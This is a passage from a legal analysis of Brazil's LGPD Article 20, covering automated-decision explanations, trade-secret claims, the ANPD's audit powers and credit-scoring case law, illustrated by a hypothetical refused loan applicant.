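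Their denial of the right is qualified. The title puts the "In" of "Inexistência" ("non-existence") in brackets, and the paper names Article 20 as the legal basis of the right. They are correct that the word "explanation" is missing, but this may not matter much. The binding text of GDPR Article 15 doesn't mention an explanation either, and the Court of Justice found a right to one in the duty to provide meaningful information. Its rulings don't bind Brazilian judges, but its reasoning applies fairly well to Brazil's law, because Article 20 places the duty to inform directly beneath the right to review, and a person can hardly use that right without the information.

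For very complex systems, Franzolin and colleagues suggest that controllers explain which factors influenced a decision instead of how the computation works. Drawing on earlier work by Almada, they describe reports that would tell people whether the system had followed its decision rules. These reports would help an applicant whose file the system had mishandled, who would then have grounds to ask for human intervention. The woman with 530 points would learn only that the lender had applied its formula correctly, but she might object that two missed payments should not count for so much.

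## Trade secrets and the regulator's power to audit

If the woman who scored 530 asks the lender for its criteria and procedures, the lender might reply that its scoring method is a trade secret. Paragraph 1 of Article 20 allows for that reply. The ANPD may then audit the lender under paragraph 2, but Mulholland and Frajhof already doubted that remedy in 2019.

### From request to audit

If the lender answers in full, the applicant learns which factors it used and how they led it to refuse her, but if it cites secrecy, she may learn only that it is keeping something from competitors. Article 20 does not require the lender to identify the secret or show that disclosure would harm its business.

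The controller still owes clear and adequate information even when it invokes trade secrecy, so a lender that wants to hide how it weights its factors should at least be able to name them. Secrecy doesn't limit the right to review either. An applicant can demand a review without knowing the reasons for the first decision, though she would have to guess what to object to.

She can also petition the ANPD if she has complained to the lender and it has not resolved the matter in time. If the ANPD decides to audit, it can look for patterns that only show up across many applications, which she could not see from her own file. For example, the formula might take points off for her neighbourhood and so lead the lender to refuse Black applicants more often.

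But suppose the lender recorded two missed payments when she had missed only one. This error isn't discrimination, so an audit could clear the lender and leave its refusal in place. Paragraph 2 gives her no right to see the audit's findings, and Frajhof points out that an expert audit does not necessarily explain the decision.

Frajhof counts at least thirteen mentions of commercial and industrial secrets in the LGPD, including in its principle of transparency, but the law does not define them. She adopts Micaela Fernandes and Camila Oliveira's distinction between commercial secrets, which concern trade and services, and industrial secrets, which concern production. They treat both as kinds of business secret. A lender's scoring formula would be a commercial secret.

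### Two criticisms of the audit

Frajhof makes two criticisms of paragraph 2 and then cites p. 271 of the joint chapter. The first is that a controller may simply assert secrecy, knowing that the audit is optional. The second is that the ANPD might be unable to audit a controller that refuses for a different reason, such as technical difficulty. The second criticism certainly comes from the joint chapter, because she cites the chapter again (p. 272) when she repeats the point. The p. 271 citation probably covers the first criticism too.

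The ANPD's general powers do little to address the worry that controllers will claim secrecy without supporting the claim. Article 55-J of the LGPD lets the ANPD supervise controllers, including by carrying out or ordering audits, and punish breaches, but it does not oblige the ANPD to audit any particular controller. The ANPD must consider the woman's petition, but it need not investigate the lender. A false claim of secrecy still carries some risk because it would breach paragraph 1, and fines under the LGPD can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infringement.

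Compulsory audits would be a poor solution because Article 20 covers so many decisions that the ANPD might have to audit a shop because a customer lost a discount. The more serious gap is that nobody has to check whether the information is really secret, since an audit under paragraph 2 covers only discrimination. In the EU, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court. Brazil could adopt a similar rule without requiring a full audit each time. The ANPD would be well placed to check these claims because *Decreto 12881* (2026), which sets out its current powers, makes it responsible for safeguarding commercial and industrial secrets, subject to the protection of personal data.

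The general powers help much more when a lender refuses to explain a decision because of technical difficulty. Paragraph 2 mentions only refusals based on secrecy, but the audit power in Article 55-J has no such condition. Paragraph 1 makes no exception for complexity, so a lender that says its model is too complicated to explain appears to be in breach, which gives the ANPD a reason to use its ordinary supervisory powers. That lender may well be in a weaker legal position than one that cites secrecy.

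Mulholland and Frajhof's doubt is fair if paragraph 2 is read alone, but the ANPD doesn't need that paragraph to act. Paragraph 2 adds an express basis for auditing a controller whose refusal to disclose information may be lawful. Auditors could still test an inscrutable model by comparing its results for different groups, even if nobody could say why it rejected a particular applicant.

### The case for secrecy

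Brazilian law protects algorithms through its statutes on industrial property, copyright and software. Frajhof writes that this protection is meant to encourage creation and free enterprise and to preserve a company's advantage over its competitors. A lender has less reason to spend years learning which borrowers repay if a rival can copy the result.

Even individual explanations can reveal a method. A rival that obtained the scores and data of four sufficiently different applicants could use school algebra to work out all four numbers in the lender's formula: the starting score and the weights of its three factors. A large neural network would be harder to recover, but with enough of its outputs the rival might build a passable imitation.

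Another worry is that disclosure will help people game the system. Frajhof reports legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that people who know how a government profiles fraudsters may change their behaviour to deceive it. How much this matters depends on the criterion disclosed. A fraudster who learns that software flags transfers above a certain amount will make smaller ones. But if a borrower learns that missed payments lower her score, the obvious way to raise it is to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to hide fraud thresholds, but a rather weak reason to hide why a lender refused a loan.

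The argument from competition is also weaker when the person seeking the information is a customer rather than a competitor. Frajhof credits Sérgio Negri, one of her examiners, with questioning whether a protection designed for disputes between competitors should apply to disputes over consumer rights and personal data. Following Ana Frazão, she also argues that business secrecy must sometimes give way to other social interests.

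Courts may be reluctant to override trade secrecy. Frajhof describes a case in which an Uber driver sought an expert examination of the company's algorithm to prove that he was an employee. The trial court allowed it, and an appeal judge limited its scope. In May 2021 a judge of the Superior Labour Court suspended it because it might expose information essential to Uber's business. Yet Brazil's Industrial Property Law already lets courts keep confidential business information under seal and bars the other party from using it outside the case.

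Frazão also raises the possibility that Brazilian courts might draw an inference against a company that refuses to open its algorithm. They already do something similar in paternity cases, where a man who refuses a DNA test is presumed to be the father unless he proves otherwise. The company could then keep its algorithm secret, but doing so would weaken its case.

### Who should see what

Frajhof looks for a position between full secrecy and full publication. She thinks there is no need to publish source code to everyone, because trusted auditors can examine it in confidence, an arrangement that Frank Pasquale calls "qualified transparency". Publishing the code also wouldn't be enough, because it reveals little about how a model behaves without the data that trained it. A controller's disclosures should therefore depend on who is asking and why.

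Someone affected by a decision needs to know, in ordinary language, what led to it. Auditors need the code, data and documentation, which they must keep confidential and use only for the investigation. The general public needs to know that the system exists, what it is for and what effects it has. Frajhof also proposes publishing a summary of each audit's main conclusions and recommendations, because people may not trust a system that only experts have seen.

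Her example is the Apple Card, a credit card Apple offered with the bank Goldman Sachs. New York's financial regulator investigated after a customer complained that he had received twenty times as much credit as his wife. The regulator found no intentional discrimination against women and published a report on its investigation without revealing sensitive data about the companies or their customers. If the ANPD published a report like this, the refused applicant would at least learn whether the lender had treated people like her fairly.

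Frajhof also discusses SyRI, a Dutch government system that scored people's risk of committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government had validated the model internally, but internal checks are a poor substitute for outside scrutiny. Because the government had not disclosed the risk indicators or how the model worked, the court could not check whether the system was proportionate or whether the government had dealt with the risk of bias.

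Matching disclosure to the recipient is sensible and answers much of the case for secrecy, since a borrower can learn why she was refused a loan without receiving the formula. But the controller first decides what to disclose, so the proposal relies on someone outside the company to correct that decision. For most borrowers this would be the ANPD, which may choose not to audit.

More recent Brazilian research also examines these conflicts. *Direito à explicação em decisões automatizadas e opacidade algorítmica* (Lopes, 2026) covers the right to explanation alongside algorithmic opacity. Two other works focus on business secrecy. *A opacidade e os segredos de negócio no mercado de dados pessoais* (Lindoso, 2024) addresses the tension between secrecy and transparency across the market for personal data, and *Segredos de negócios, proteção de dados pessoais e inteligência artificial* (Fujimoto,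 2023) approaches the subject from commercial law.

### Credit scores before the LGPD

Brazil had to reconcile explanation with secrecy in credit scoring well before the LGPD. The Consumer Protection Code of 1990 gives people access to the records companies hold about them and to the sources of those records. Companies must correct mistakes within five working days and may not keep negative information for more than five years.

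The Positive Credit Registry Law of 2011 goes further by letting people learn the main elements and criteria of a credit-risk analysis, "resguardado o segredo empresarial" ("with business secrecy protected"), and request a review of a fully automated decision. Frajhof regards these two rights as forerunners of Article 20. Paragraph 1 of that article has much the same structure, but the LGPD applies beyond credit and adds the audit.

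In a 2014 test case (Special Appeal 1.419.697/RS), the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, held that credit scoring was lawful and did not require the consumer's consent. When a consumer asks, companies must provide clear, precise and detailed information about the data they considered and where it came from. They need not reveal the scoring method, which the court treated as a business secret. Companies that use sensitive data, or data unrelated to credit risk, can be liable for the harm even without fault. The court later restated its position on consent and information in Súmula 550, a summary of its case law.

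Under this ruling, the woman with 530 points could learn that the lender used her income, her time in the job and a record of two missed payments. If she had made one of those payments on time, she could have the record corrected. But she would not learn that the missed payments had lowered her score by 160 points. Frajhof criticises the ruling because consumers who don't know how much each item mattered can't understand their scores or tell whether the criteria are abusive.

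The ruling leaves some room for explanations that go beyond listing the data but don't reveal the formula. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that missed payments counted most against her, or that she would have qualified with one fewer missed payment, without disclosing any of the formula's weights. The 2011 law's "main elements and criteria" arguably already include this information. Article 20 of the LGPD provides a stronger basis for it, because the controller must also describe the procedures used for the decision. The court decided the case four years before Congress passed the LGPD, and Frajhof leaves open whether the court will revise its position.

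### What the ANPD has done

The ANPD took up these issues in a consultation on AI and automated decisions that ran from 6 November 2024 to 24 January 2025. It asked fifteen questions, including one on what information controllers should provide under paragraph 1 and when secrecy justifies withholding it. The ANPD (2025) summarised the 124 submissions in Technical Note 12/2025, signed on 3 April. Half of the submissions came from individuals, a quarter from companies, 22% from non-profit organisations and 3% from public institutions. About 56% of participants said they were answering on behalf of an organisation that processes personal data.

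Participants broadly agreed that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people challenge a decision. They also agreed that people need to understand the rules behind the decision, though not necessarily the technical workings, and that controllers should be able to protect their secrets. They disagreed about how far that protection extends. Some counted the method of processing, confidential company data and strategic information as secret, while others wanted full explanations. Some held that technical information such as formulas falls outside the transparency principle, which is close to the Superior Court of Justice's position in 2014.

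Some participants also suggested audits to test whether a claim of secrecy is true. Such audits would fill the gap in paragraph 2 better than a search for discrimination. The problem arose on a small scale in the consultation, where the ANPD withheld some submissions from the public at the participants' request, on grounds of commercial or industrial secrecy.

The note records opinions, and under the ANPD's rules such a consultation does not represent its final position. The note usually attributes views to "some" participants without counting them, so it doesn't show how much support each view had. Many participants wanted the ANPD to issue guidelines on clear answers, adapted to different sectors. Others wanted it to wait for Congress to finish Bill 2338/2023. Brasscom (2025), a technology industry association, asked it to start by distinguishing carefully between complex systems, AI systems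 and AI models.

After the note came out in May 2025, Furtado (2025) observed in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that the right to review was already in force but its use in practice remained unclear. The ANPD (2025) later put data subjects' rights first among its proposed enforcement priorities for 2026–2027 in Technical Note 54/2025. AI and emerging technologies are also on the final list, according to the compliance vendor Brownpipe.

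The ANPD does not appear to have issued a binding rule on Article 20, or published an audit under its paragraph 2, by early December 2026. In a status report on its 2025–2026 agenda, it still listed data subjects' rights as needing regulation. By May 2026 its staff were proposing a public consultation on the 2027–2028 agenda, according to Technical Note 20/2026 (ANPD, 2026).
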